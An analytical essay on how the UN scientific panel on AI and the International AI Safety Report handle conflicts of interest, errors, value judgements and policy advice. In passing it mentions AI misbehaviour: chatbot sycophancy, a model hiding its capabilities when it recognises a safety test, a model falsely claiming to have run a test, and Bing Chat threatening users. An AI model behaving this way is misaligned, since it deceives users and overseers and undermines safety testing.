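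Excluding company employees would not remove the industry's influence, because university researchers take company grants and much of the evidence comes from the developers. The Panel's brief on the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident relied partly on the two companies' accounts, and would have done so no matter who wrote it.

A rule that members must withdraw from discussions in which they have an interest would keep most of the benefit of their expertise. A member from Google could help to assess the evidence on AI in hospitals but leave the room when the Panel discussed Google's models. Colleagues could still ask her factual questions. Such a rule works only if the Panel knows every member's interests. Outsiders can trust it only if they know it exists, and the Panel has not published one.

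### Ukraine's objection to the Russian nominee

Ukraine abstained in the February vote because of the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov. According to the United Nations, Ukraine's delegate said that, "based on available information", Neznamov had close links with Russian institutions and a management role at a leading state-owned bank. The delegate called this a potential conflict of interest.

The members' promise to take no instructions does not fully answer this objection, because people can favour their employer without being told to. This applies equally to someone who works for Microsoft. Ukraine was at war with Russia and had its own reasons to object, but its argument should be taken as seriously as Oweke's about American companies.

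The references in the preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI offer a small example of why declarations would help. They include a company post about GigaChat, a language model from the state-owned Russian bank Sberbank, and a trade article on the diagnostic accuracy of a health assistant built on it. The post is easy to explain, since it appears among references to open models from Meta, Mistral and many others. Nobody outside the Panel can tell who proposed either source. If a member had ties to Sberbank, a published declaration and a rule on withdrawal would show whether that member had helped assess its products.

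### Other scientists

Scientists can hold authors to account by finding their mistakes. The only penalty they can impose is damage to a reputation, but both reports have authors with reputations worth protecting. For this to work, authors must disclose their sources and reasoning, and both reports publish long lists of references.

The UN Panel's members do much of the checking themselves. Bengio told the General Assembly that they had divided into seven working groups and that each group could read the others' drafts and attend their meetings. At the end, every member could approve or refuse the whole report, and the report would have recorded any refusal, but nobody refused. Ressa added that a member who cannot support a passage can record their dissent, which "stays visible". The preliminary report records no dissent, so outsiders have not yet seen this safeguard in use.

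The members also assessed some of their own research. The references include work by at least five of them: Bengio, Sonia Livingstone, Qinghua Lu, Bilal Mateen and Bernhard Schölkopf. This is hard to avoid when a body recruits leading experts, and it would be odd to leave out a good study because a member wrote it. But people tend to overrate their own papers, so there is good reason to have outsiders read the draft, as happens with the Safety Report.

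A week after the report appeared, Tucker and colleagues carried out something like an outside review. They complained that the report smoothed over disagreements and warned about developers assessing their own products while relying on evidence from developers and organisations close to them. The general complaint is fair, but one of their examples is weak, because the estimate of how quickly AI agents are progressing on software tasks matches the work of METR, an independent evaluator. They also misquote the disclaimer as saying that "no member endorses every point", when it says only that no member is expected to.

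The Panel has no duty to answer these criticisms. In October, three of the five critics published their article on the September brief. In it, Tucker and colleagues still listed the Panel's "structural opacity" among their four main concerns.

### The glacier error

The IPCC had a similar gap in its procedures until a mistake forced it to change them. Its 2007 report on the impacts of climate change stated that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at the current rate. Glaciers of that size could not melt so quickly. The authors had taken the date from a report by the conservation group WWF, which had taken it from a 1999 magazine article. Reviewers, including the Japanese government, had questioned the passage before publication, but the date stayed in.

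In November 2009, a paper from India's environment ministry challenged the IPCC's view of the glaciers, and the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed it as "voodoo science". Glaciologists then traced the date to its source, and in January 2010, more than two years after publishing its report, the IPCC expressed regret for the error.

In March 2010 Pachauri and the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, asked the InterAcademy Council, which represented national science academies, to review how the IPCC worked. In August its committee concluded that the assessment process was successful overall, but that the authors had not given enough weight to reviewers' comments on the glaciers. It also found that the IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy for its leaders and authors, and recommended a strict one. Governments adopted a policy in May 2011, along with a procedure for handling errors.

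Three things made the correction possible. Glaciologists had their own data, so they could show that the date was impossible without depending on the IPCC. The IPCC had kept the reviewers' comments, so the committee could see that a reviewer had raised the problem in time. And the IPCC's member governments could impose new rules on it.

AI reports are less well placed on the first point. If a report overstates what an unreleased model can do, the developer's staff are best able to notice, but they may not be free to say so publicly. If they review the report, they can at least warn the writers of errors before publication. This is a better reason to involve companies than the hope that their employees will share secrets as authors.

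The AI reports also depend heavily on sources without peer review. The UN Panel, for example, cites company blogs and news articles, which are often the only sources available on recent systems. The IPCC's mistaken glacier date also came from a source without peer review, and it shows how a weak source can gain authority through repetition.

### The courts

The law gives outsiders almost no way to hold the UN Panel to account. Under a 1946 convention, experts on mission are immune from legal action over what they say, write or do in their work. In the 1990s, companies in Malaysia sued a UN human rights expert, Param Cumaraswamy, for defamation after he spoke to a magazine about the country's courts. The International Court of Justice advised in 1999 that he was immune. A technology company that sued over a thematic brief it considered defamatory would very probably face the same immunity.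 The Secretary-General can waive the immunity where it would obstruct justice, but the decision belongs to the UN.

This immunity helps a panel that writes about some of the richest companies in the world, because even a hopeless lawsuit can frighten an author. National open-records laws also do not apply to the UN, so nobody can sue for the members' declarations or the minutes of their meetings.

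The Safety Report's writers have no comparable immunity. Most of the Secretariat works for a British government institute, and Britain's Freedom of Information Act gives anyone the right to request records that a government department holds. A department can refuse for several reasons, including harm to international relations, and that exemption could easily cover a foreign nominee's comments on a draft. But a regulator can review the refusal, and a tribunal can hear an appeal. The public therefore has a legal way to seek the Safety Report's records that it lacks for the UN Panel's, even though the report's rules on interests are vaguer.

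In 2018 the US Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to advise it and the president. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. The commission met in private. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group in Washington, asked for its records and sued in 2019 when it did not get them.

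The judge, Trevor McFadden, ruled that December that the commission was a government agency under the Freedom of Information Act, and so had to respond to requests for its records. In June 2020 he ruled that it was also an advisory committee under a separate law, which required it to open its meetings and make its papers available. The government had argued that a body could not be both. The commission then held public meetings before it delivered its final report in March 2021.

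The rulings gave outsiders the means to examine whether the commission's advice was good and whether its members were biased, but did not address either question. The first ruling came after the commission had already sent Congress an interim report.

The comparison with the AI reports is imperfect because the commission recommended laws and spending from which several members' companies stood to gain or lose directly, whereas neither AI report is allowed to recommend policy. Open meetings would also create a problem for the UN Panel. The EU's delegate wanted safeguards to keep members' employers out of the Panel's internal discussions, and public meetings would let them in. Publishing summaries after a report comes out, as Tucker and colleagues propose, would avoid most of this problem, because companies could no longer use what they learned to press for changes to the draft.

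### The public

Ordinary readers cannot vote on the authors or formally question them. They depend on what the two bodies choose to publish and on journalists who look for the rest.

On 25 September 2026, four days after the Panel released its brief on the OpenAI incident, the British newspaper Byline Times published *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026). Ahmed alleges that the "supposedly independent" Panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it has assessed. According to the headline, which names OpenAI and Anthropic, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after the newspaper investigated.

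A conflict of interest exists when somebody has a reason to favour one conclusion, whether or not it affects their judgement, so acknowledging a conflict is not admitting bias. It is also unclear which conclusion such donors would want. Investors in OpenAI might prefer a mild account of the incident, while philanthropists who fund safety research might prefer an alarming one, and some people both invest in OpenAI and fund safety research.

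The brief does not show whether the panel was captured. It drew governments' attention to an embarrassing failure at OpenAI, which a captured panel might have left out. But Tucker and colleagues thought it blamed the model too much and the company too little, which would suit OpenAI's investors. Honest judgement could equally explain both choices.

The safeguards Ressa described to the General Assembly in June may be adequate, but if members had published their interests when they were appointed, a newspaper could have reported the same ties only as ones the Panel had already declared and dealt with. A newspaper could investigate the Safety Report in the same way, and the report's general promise of openness would be little help in responding.

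### Can the reports correct their errors?

After the glacier affair, the IPCC adopted a procedure that distinguishes mistakes from findings overtaken by later research. When somebody reports a possible mistake, the leaders of the relevant working group have it checked, and the IPCC publishes a correction if one is needed. It leaves new research for the next assessment.

AI reports especially need to distinguish outdated claims from mistakes, because their figures change so often. Suppose a report cites a study for the claim that the best AI agents can complete five-hour programming tasks. If a new model can complete ten-hour tasks a month later, the claim is out of date, and the next edition can replace it. If the study's figure was actually two hours, the authors made a mistake. If the next edition printed the right figure without noting the error, a ministry that had already used the wrong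 one in a speech or a draft law would probably assume that the technology had changed.

Neither AI report appears to have a published procedure for correcting errors. The Safety Report's 2024 rules cover disputes before publication but not errors found afterwards. Its Key Updates and yearly editions provide frequent chances to fix a mistake, but nothing obliges the writers to point it out. The UN Panel has made a general "commitment to revision" and promised to keep a list of earlier versions of its brief. Readers could compare the versions to find the changes, but would have to guess which ones corrected errors.

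At little expense, each body could give an address for reporting errors, have someone other than the original author examine them, and keep a dated public list of corrections. Publishing often would not replace this process. The glacier date stood for more than two years, and a mistake that lasted as long in the UN Panel's first report could pass through two annual reports before anyone withdrew it.

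## Can a scientific report be neutral about policy?

Both AI reports assume that scientists establish the facts and governments decide what to do about them. Members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI call their mandate "scientific, not political". They promise a "balanced" analysis, meaning one that weighs the data "without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism". If they succeed, a minister who wants to regulate AI and one who doesn't should find their report equally useful.

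Philosophers call the principle behind this division the value-free ideal. As Douglas explains in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, it allows moral and political values to influence which projects scientists take on, how they treat human subjects and how others apply the results. It excludes those values only from the core of the work, in which scientists classify and interpret their data and decide which hypotheses to believe. There it allows only "epistemic" values, such as simplicity and explanatory power, because they help in the search for truth.

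Most philosophers who specialise in the subject now reject the ideal of value-free science, though Brown notes that the matter is not completely settled. Scientists are more attached to it. Gundersen interviewed climate scientists who had written for the IPCC for *Value-Free yet Policy-Relevant?* and found that they accepted the ideal but also held views about their moral responsibility and being useful to policymakers that conflict with it. People who write AI reports face the same conflict whenever they decide what to cover, how to define it and how much evidence to demand.

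### Choosing what to cover

The Safety Report is about risks, while the UN Panel's mandate also covers opportunities and impacts. The UK government's interim edition of May 2024 argued that people can safely enjoy the benefits of general-purpose AI only if its risks are under control. It focused on this type of AI because it had advanced especially fast, and stated that it did not assess all of the technology's effects on society. Even so, it covered bias, privacy and the other subjects that the 2026 edition dropped. It also had sections on market concentration and on the gap between countries in access to AI, which the 2026 edition lacks.

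Bengio's foreword gives a reason for the narrower focus, besides leaving room for the UN Panel. Frontier risks are the most uncertain, so careful analysis of them can be especially valuable. This is sensible, but it depends on a judgement about what governments need. One could equally argue that they gain more from analysis of well-documented harms, because they can act on it at once. The Indian minister's foreword to the same edition stresses inclusion and fair access to computing power and data, which he considers closely tied to AI safety in the Global South.

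The UN Panel's wider remit hasn't ended the argument. During the 2025 negotiations, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wanted the resolution to name four working groups, on capabilities and risks, impacts, accessibility, and sustainable development, and to adopt a broad definition of risk. The Panel's preliminary report covers seven areas, including health, the economy, democracy and child safety, but Tucker and colleagues objected that it puts frontier AI and catastrophic risk first and covers inequality and the everyday harms of existing systems in much less depth. They noted that these priorities match the research interests of some of the Panel's best-known members.

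The report's contents only partly support this complaint. At least three of the eight sections in its main chapter on the evidence are about inequality between countries or the concentration of AI in a few firms. However, Tucker and colleagues are right that the Panel does not explain its priorities. The members write that they concentrated on "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks, but not how they decided which were most pressing.

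Other critics think governments have already heard too much about risk. Bommasani recounts that US Vice-President J.D. Vance declined to discuss AI safety at the Paris summit and said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" instead. Vance was speaking about the summit rather than the report, but a government with his outlook has little use for a report on risks alone, even an accurate one.

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, thought that the choice of subject was a poor argument against the value-free ideal, because scientists make that choice before the science begins. This defence of the ideal works less well for an assessment, which governments commission partly to learn what deserves their attention. The choice of subject is therefore part of the advice.

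A narrow report can still be fair if readers know that it is narrow. The leaflet in a box of pills lists side effects, not evidence that the pills work, and few patients conclude from it that medicine is harmful. But a narrow report can mislead readers who take it for a full account. For example, a health ministry might be considering AI software that screens for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The UN Panel's members report that such software has helped to screen over 600,000 people in India, where a network of clinics could treat those who needed it. A ministry that consulted only the Safety Report would learn about the unreliability of AI but not about those patients.

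### Defining AI

Even a report's definitions can be criticised as political. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026), who researches AI and the humanities at Cambridge, argues that the UN Panel's definition of AI favours the industry because it does not mention the people who build AI systems. Salvaggio compares it with two OECD definitions and one from the EU's AI Act.

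| Definition | Key words | Where people appear |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "for a given set of human-defined objectives" | People set the objectives and design the system to be more or less autonomous |
| OECD, 2023 | "for explicit or implicit objectives" | The text no longer mentions who sets the objectives or designs the system |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Design returns, but the source of the objectives is still missing |
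| UN Panel, 2026 | "perceive, learn and act" | The text mentions neither design nor objectives |

Salvaggio worries that countries without their own AI researchers will adopt the UN wording and the outlook that comes with it. He finds the same outlook elsewhere in the Panel's report, such as in the statement that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", a habit of flattering their users. In his account, developers strengthened this habit by training the chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and executives released the chatbots because their business depends on keeping users engaged. After reading his account, a regulator may investigate the company instead of looking for the technical remedy that the Panel's wording may suggest.

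He is right about the wording, but the definitions matter less than he suggests. The EU's lawmakers put design back in, so the definitions don't show a steady drift. A definition of AI also doesn't have to settle who is responsible for it. The AI Act's definition determines which systems the law covers, and other articles give duties to the companies that supply and use them. Dropping "human-defined" also makes sense because a model can acquire aims in training that nobody gave it. A definition that required human-defined objectives might exclude the systems that worry people most.

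Salvaggio's claim that the people responsible are "effectively absent" from the Panel's report is too strong. The Panel writes that 91% of notable AI models in 2025 came from the private sector, that many decisions about safeguards and release "sit inside private firms", and that assurance of safety largely depends on developers' goodwill. Salvaggio himself quotes its statement that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm.

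His argument is stronger when he examines single sentences, though he sometimes overcorrects. He writes that the Panel mistakes "engineered behavior for emergent behavior", but developers do not intend everything their models do. A company would probably not want a model that recognises a safety test and hides what it can do. Just as a carmaker is responsible for brakes it did not mean to make faulty, a company can be responsible for model behaviour it did not intend. The Panel could call that behaviour unexpected and still name the company that trained and released the model.

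Salvaggio recommends the IPCC as an example because it regularly reminds readers that human activity causes global warming. But governments can easily accept the phrase "human activity" because it does not single anyone out. Salvaggio asks the UN Panel to name particular companies and the people who run them, which is more like the income figures that governments cut from the IPCC's 2014 summary. The Panel is free to do this, though, because no government approves its text.

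### How sure is sure enough?

Even a panel that agrees on its subject and its terms has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to state a finding. Rudner argued that this decision always involves values. No amount of evidence proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists must judge when they have enough to accept or reject it, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. They should want to be surer that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

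Philosophers call this inductive risk, meaning the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim. How serious an error is depends on its consequences. Statistical tests do not remove this risk. Researchers who use the common 5% significance level accept that, when there is no real effect, they will report one in about one of every twenty tests. They could use 1% instead, and Rudner quotes a statistics textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about the usual levels.

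Douglas shows that the same problem can arise while scientists are still recording their data. In a study published in 1978, researchers gave three groups of rats different doses of dioxin, a toxic chemical, and gave none to a fourth group. After two years they examined slides of the rats' livers for tumours. Three other groups of experts re-examined the slides over the next 14 years and came to different conclusions about how many showed cancer. Classifying too many doubtful slides as healthy makes dioxin look safer than it is, while classifying too many as cancerous can lead to needless regulation. The US state of Maine weakened its water standards based on a re-examination funded by industry.

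Researchers who study deception by AI models also have to classify ambiguous evidence. Suppose a model tells a user that it has run a test when it hasn't. One reader of the transcript may record this as a lie and another as an ordinary mistake. If a study contains hundreds of such transcripts, the way readers tend to classify them could determine whether the study reports that deception is common or rare.

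A simple calculation shows how costs affect the decision to state a finding. Suppose a panel thinks that a hazard is real with probability p. If it asserts the hazard and is wrong, there is a false alarm, which might lead to needless rules. If it does not assert the hazard and the hazard is real, there is a miss. Assume that being right costs nothing. The expected cost of asserting the hazard is then (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm, and the expected cost of silence is p × the cost of a miss. Asserting the hazard is worthwhile when p is greater than this threshold:

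cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 1 ÷ 2, or 50%, and a panel that puts the probability at 10% should leave the sentence out. If a miss is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ 20, or 5%, and the same panel should include it. Two members could agree about every study, and about the 10%, and still disagree about whether the sentence belongs in the report, without either having made a scientific mistake.

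Other institutions set their thresholds in much the same way. Douglas points out that emergency rooms treat many healthy people as possible heart attack patients so that they miss very few real ones, whereas courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. AI companies do this too. Bengio and colleagues report that several added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A biological attack would be far worse than the burden of extra safeguards, so a low probability that the models would help was enough to justify them.

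### Can scientists leave the threshold to others?

The best-known reply to Rudner is Jeffrey's (1956) argument that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because their task is to say how probable each one is and let others decide what to do about it. On this view, the panel in the example should report only "10%", and each government can decide whether to act or wait based on how much it fears a miss. This suits an international report particularly well because the same error can harm some of its readers more than others. A false alarm about open models, for example, might do more harm to a country that relies on them than to one that doesn't.

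The philosopher Gregor Betz has extended the reply to cases where nobody can calculate a probability. Scientists can hedge a claim until it is practically certain, for instance by saying that something is possible or that it follows if a certain assumption holds. A panel that doesn't know whether AI makes real cyberattacks easier could still safely write that it does if laboratory results carry over to ordinary networks. Betz considers the IPCC's careful language a good example of this method.

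Rudner had anticipated the first part of this reply. He wrote that to report a probability of 10% is to accept the hypothesis that the probability is 10%, and that scientists need to decide whether the evidence for that is good enough. Douglas agrees and adds a practical difficulty. Researchers who study causes of death often rely on death certificates, which are unreliable for some rare cancers. Nobody knows exactly how unreliable they are, so the researchers cannot include the error in their final figure and have to decide whether the certificates are good enough to use.

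Rudner's point is correct but may not matter much in practice. A value judgement may affect whether a panel reports a range of 5% to 20% or 4% to 22%, but few governments would change their policy because of that difference. Values have much more influence when a panel has to turn numbers into words. If IPCC authors' estimates run from 60% to 72%, and "likely" requires at least 66%, they have to choose between that word and a weaker one, knowing that ministers will react differently to each. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* defends a stronger version of Rudner's conclusion, partly by arguing that advisers cannot avoid such judgements when they communicate their results to policymakers.

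Hedging can also make a statement true but useless. In their summary, Bengio and colleagues call it "plausible" that AI progress up to 2030 will slow down, continue at its recent pace or speed up dramatically. This is fair, given the evidence, but Jeffrey's division of labour works only if the scientists can supply a probability, and a government can't compare "plausible" with a threshold of 5% or 50%. The 2026 edition partly addresses this problem by drawing on forecasts and scenarios from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute.

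Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, proposes a compromise in which scientists state the values behind their advice as separate premises, without endorsing them. A panel could write that the evidence puts the probability of a hazard at about 10%, which is enough to justify a warning for anyone who considers missing a real hazard at least nine times as bad as a false alarm. The panel would not have to say whether a miss is that bad. Carrier also wants scientists to draw up several policy packages for different social goals, which would bring them close to recommending policy.

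Carrier's proposal is probably the most useful of these for the AI reports. It accepts that values influence the advice and lets readers substitute their own. It would not help with the doubtful transcripts, because no report can list every small judgement behind its data. But a panel could state how sure it was of its main findings and what standard it had applied to them. Rudner thought that scientists become more objective by being precise about their value judgements.

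### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Governments face inductive risk too, and the evidence dilemma is one form of it. Bengio and colleagues describe the costs of both acting early and waiting. The UN Panel's executive summary mentions only the cost of waiting, which is that it may be too late to decide by the time the evidence exists. A minister who read only that summary would have more reason to act early.

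Researchers have argued about how much evidence a government should demand before it regulates AI. The dispute became heated in 2024 over SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have imposed safety duties on the developers of the most powerful models. On 24 September, shortly before the governor vetoed the bill, 17 researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that if policymakers want "highly committal" policies, the evidence of risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard", and warned that major laws passed without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good. They also wanted researchers to study the "marginal" risk of AI, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines.

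The AI newsletter Transformer noted that many of the people calling for evidence-based policy were sceptical of catastrophic risk and opposed the bill. It took their calls to imply that governments should ignore such risks until someone found evidence of them.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, made the fullest case against a high standard of evidence. They argue that the existing evidence is biased, so a government that waits for it will systematically neglect some risks. One source of bias is that companies disclose only what suits them. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Researchers can easily tell when a model insults an ethnic group, but not when it subtly associates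 the group with worse jobs. Finally, there is no evidence of an unprecedented disaster until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

A panel can summarise the literature without adding any bias of its own and still pass on the literature's bias to its readers. The UN Panel's members acknowledge that most evidence on the effects of AI comes from rich, English-speaking settings. Casper and colleagues give the example of fairness research, which has concentrated on Western concerns such as race and gender and paid less attention to caste in India.

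Casper and colleagues also compare today's calls for more evidence with those of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. They print three quotations, one about tobacco, one about climate change and one about AI, and invite readers to guess which is which. The exercise is a good warning about motives, but it doesn't show that the AI sceptics are wrong. By 1965, when a doctor gave the tobacco quotation to Congress, there was already strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer. The evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe is much weaker, so it is more reasonable to ask for more.

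They make a similar point about conflicts of interest. The 2024 statement did not mention that five of its 17 signatories had ties to companies. The five included a vice-president at Meta and several founders of AI firms. This omission was a real failing, and the note added in October 2024 did little to correct it, because it said only that some authors had unlisted affiliations. The undisclosed ties are a reason to check the statement's argument carefully, but they do not refute it.

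Casper and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of law. "Substantive" regulation limits what developers may do, for example by banning the release of certain models. "Process" regulation governs how they work, for example by making them register their largest models, assess the risks or report serious incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they think it is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner, because such laws produce the missing evidence. They list 15 suitable measures, including protection for whistleblowers and a national institute to study AI risks.

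The threshold formula shows why both sides may be right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that banning the release of a type of model would do 50 units of harm if the danger is not real and 100 units of good if it is. The threshold for a ban is then 50 ÷ 150, or 33%. Registration would do only 10 units of good if the danger is real, but its paperwork would do just 1 unit of harm if it is not. Its threshold is 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%. If the probability of danger is 10%, the government should require registration but not impose the ban. A high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policies is therefore compatible with a low one for measures that impose little burden.

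In July 2025 the same 17 researchers and three others published a longer article in *Science*, which Stanford HAI publicized in *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*. They no longer ask for a "high evidentiary standard". They acknowledge that the tobacco industry exploited uncertainty, and recommend that governments encourage testing before release, protect outside researchers who look for flaws, and require companies to disclose more about their safety practices. Casper and colleagues had asked for much the same. The *Science* version also lists several authors' links to companies.

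Some disagreement remains about how much these requirements would burden developers. Registering a model takes little effort, but a thorough assessment by paid outsiders may take months, which would be harder for a small company than for Google. Casper and colleagues reply that the leading developers have already promised to do the most burdensome items on their list. That answers the objection only for those developers, so a law of this kind would probably need to exempt smaller ones.

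Rishi Bommasani and Stephen Casper, the lead authors on the two sides, both belong to the 2026 Safety Report's writing group. This may help explain why the report describes the evidence dilemma without saying how much evidence a government should wait for. Its writers would have had trouble agreeing on an answer, and any answer would have depended on values that differ among the governments reading it.

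### When more research deepens a conflict

Daniel Sarewitz, a scholar of science policy, argued in 2004 that more evidence often makes such disputes worse. Nature is so complicated that every side can find sound facts to support its position, and more research gives each side more of them. In the debate over genetically modified crops, plant geneticists tended to emphasise how precisely they could alter a plant, while ecologists tended to emphasise how unpredictably it might behave in a field. Both were doing good science, but they were studying different things, so each side in the political debate could choose the experts it preferred. Sarewitz concluded that people should discuss their conflict over values openly and settle it politically before they turn to science for help.

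The UN Panel's members cite two conflicting findings on AI and jobs. In an American study, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. A trade union can quote the American study and an employers' federation the Danish data, and both will be quoting the Panel accurately. The members explain the difference by saying that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That is a reasonable reading, but the union and the employers can still disagree about which Danish institutions their country should copy.

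Sarewitz's argument applies less well when people want the same thing and disagree only about the facts. Better evidence settled the dispute over the Himalayan glaciers because nobody's values depended on the 2035 date. Many questions about AI are similar, such as whether a safeguard stops a known attack, and a panel can expect more research to produce agreement on them. On jobs, a government first has to decide how much extra output it would want in return for fewer openings for young workers. It can then ask the Panel for evidence on how large that trade-off is likely to be.

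## Should the reports recommend policies?

Neither the Safety Report nor the UN Panel is allowed to tell governments which policies to adopt, but in practice both come closer to giving advice than their rules suggest. There is a good case for a middle course, which is to compare the consequences of several policies and leave the choice to governments.

### The two rules

The UK government's 2024 rules require the Safety Report to be "neutral on policy issues" and to make no policy recommendations. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues use slightly looser wording, writing that the report makes no "specific policy recommendations", which leaves room for general ones. They add that neither the report nor its Expert Advisory Panel endorses "any particular policy or regulatory approach".

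The UN Panel's rule is weaker. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes its task as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", a phrase the IPCC has long used about its own work. Under this rule, an adviser on speed limits can report that a lower limit would save lives and describe several ways to enforce it, as long as she doesn't tell the town to adopt it. If she had to be neutral, she couldn't favour any limit. At the launch on 1 July 2026, Ressa told reporters that the Panel gives governments "the evidence and the options", according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General*. UN News' *‘The science is here’* (2026) also uses the phrase "evidence and options".

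### Does the preliminary report keep to the rule?

Most of the preliminary report describes research, but three statements in its governance section express views on policy. The members write that "a balanced approach" would combine hard law, such as binding legislation, with soft law, such as voluntary commitments and technical standards. They call platforms for dialogue between frontier developers, governments and scientists "critical", and they consider a UN-based platform "one promising option" for hosting that dialogue.

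The first statement doesn't tell governments what to do, but it calls a mix of two kinds of rule "balanced", and few governments would want an unbalanced approach. A government that relies only on voluntary commitments will infer that the members think it has made a mistake. Because the report elsewhere uses "balanced" to mean weighing evidence without bias, applying the word to a policy makes a preference sound like a finding.

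The second statement follows a real observation by the members, who list the existing venues, including AI summits and standards bodies, and find each of them "thematic, partial and ad hoc". This shows a need for something more lasting only if one wants governments and companies to coordinate. The third statement is the most awkward, because in it a UN body praises the UN, and the United States had already said it would rather work with "like-minded nations". The members cite no source for any of the three statements, although they do for every other point in the same list.

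Elsewhere the members are firmer, writing that "legal incentives are needed" for companies to develop safer systems and that AI agents are a change that "demands action". They also argue against banning minors from all generative AI, which they say would conflict with the technology's benefits in education and healthcare and "will not protect adults".

Readers can test such sentences by rewriting them in the form "if a government wants X, the evidence suggests Y". The report's statement that liability rules must take account of who controls an AI agent passes, because a government that wants somebody to pay for the damage an agent does needs courts that can establish who was in control. "Legal incentives are needed" would pass if the members had shown that other incentives had failed, but they offer little evidence of this in that passage. The sentence about the UN was persuasive because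 it left out the "if", and it becomes almost empty when rewritten: if a government wants a permanent dialogue open to every country, an organisation of nearly every country could host it.

By this test, the members went against the intent of their rule in a few places. They did follow its wording, since they did not tell any government to pass a particular law.

A report that only lists options can still favour one kind of remedy by giving it more space. The September brief on the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident lists options without recommending any. Tucker and colleagues point out that it acknowledges the need for several layers of protection but then, in their reading, concentrates on alignment and technical controls.

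The brief made no recommendations, but the publicity on the day it came out left out most of its remaining caution and presented it as making one. In the press notice, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI quoted one of its members, Qinghua Lu: "We need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". The UN's news service reported the brief as a call for action, in a story that also appears on Global Issues as *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026).

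### Did the Safety Report recommend layered safeguards?

Similarly, journalists reported that the 2026 Safety Report recommended combining several safety measures, such as testing before release and monitoring afterwards, so that one could catch what another missed. Bengio and colleagues wrote that layering safeguards, which engineers call defence in depth, can make AI systems more robust, but they did not recommend it.

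Suppose that each of three safeguards misses one attack in ten. If they fail independently, the share of attacks that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If the same trick defeats all three, the share is still one in ten. Researchers can find out which case is closer to the truth, but a recommendation would also have to judge whether the extra protection is worth the cost of two more safeguards, which research can't establish.

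The step the journalist added was small, because hardly any reader wants more attacks to succeed. Authors who report that something works should expect people to think they favour it.

### The case for abstaining

At the July launch, an Al Jazeera reporter asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before their release. Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work and "pollute" its ability to provide evidence. Later in the briefing, he distinguished truth from preferences and said that "when they mix, the truth gets distorted".

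A minister who opposes licences for AI developers has a motive to dispute everything in a chapter on cyberattacks if it ends by calling for licences. If the chapter doesn't call for them, she can accept its evidence and still argue that licences would not help. Ressa presumably meant this when she said that the report was usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

Abstaining also gives each body a clear job. The Panel supplies evidence, and governments discuss what to do about it at the Global Dialogue. António Guterres kept to this division at the launch. According to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), he drew his own lesson for governments ("Do not wait") and left before the Co-Chairs presented their findings, "in full respect for the Panel's independence".

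Bengio's main example was the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries, but the IPCC does not recommend policies either. Delegates fought over the 2014 figures because governments had to approve the text. The episode instead supports keeping governments out of the drafting, which both AI bodies already do.

Avoiding recommendations also hasn't won every government's support. The United States declined to back the 2026 Safety Report and voted against appointing the Panel's members, although both bodies had promised not to prescribe policies. Recommendations might have driven away other governments too, but we can't know.

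The Co-Chairs also found it hard to avoid recommending policies when questioned. Ressa said that the most urgent change was to move from moderating content to regulating the systems that spread it: "You regulate the persuasion and manipulation machinery itself." Bengio said that countries without the most advanced models could not manage the challenge individually. When a Reuters reporter asked whether that meant these countries needed a broader initiative, he replied, "I didn't say it, but yeah," according to the United Nations transcript.

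### The case for recommending

An AFP reporter put the opposing argument to them. She said the IPCC had spent decades explaining the science of climate change and "it didn't work", and asked whether a panel that could not recommend anything was bound to fail in the same way.

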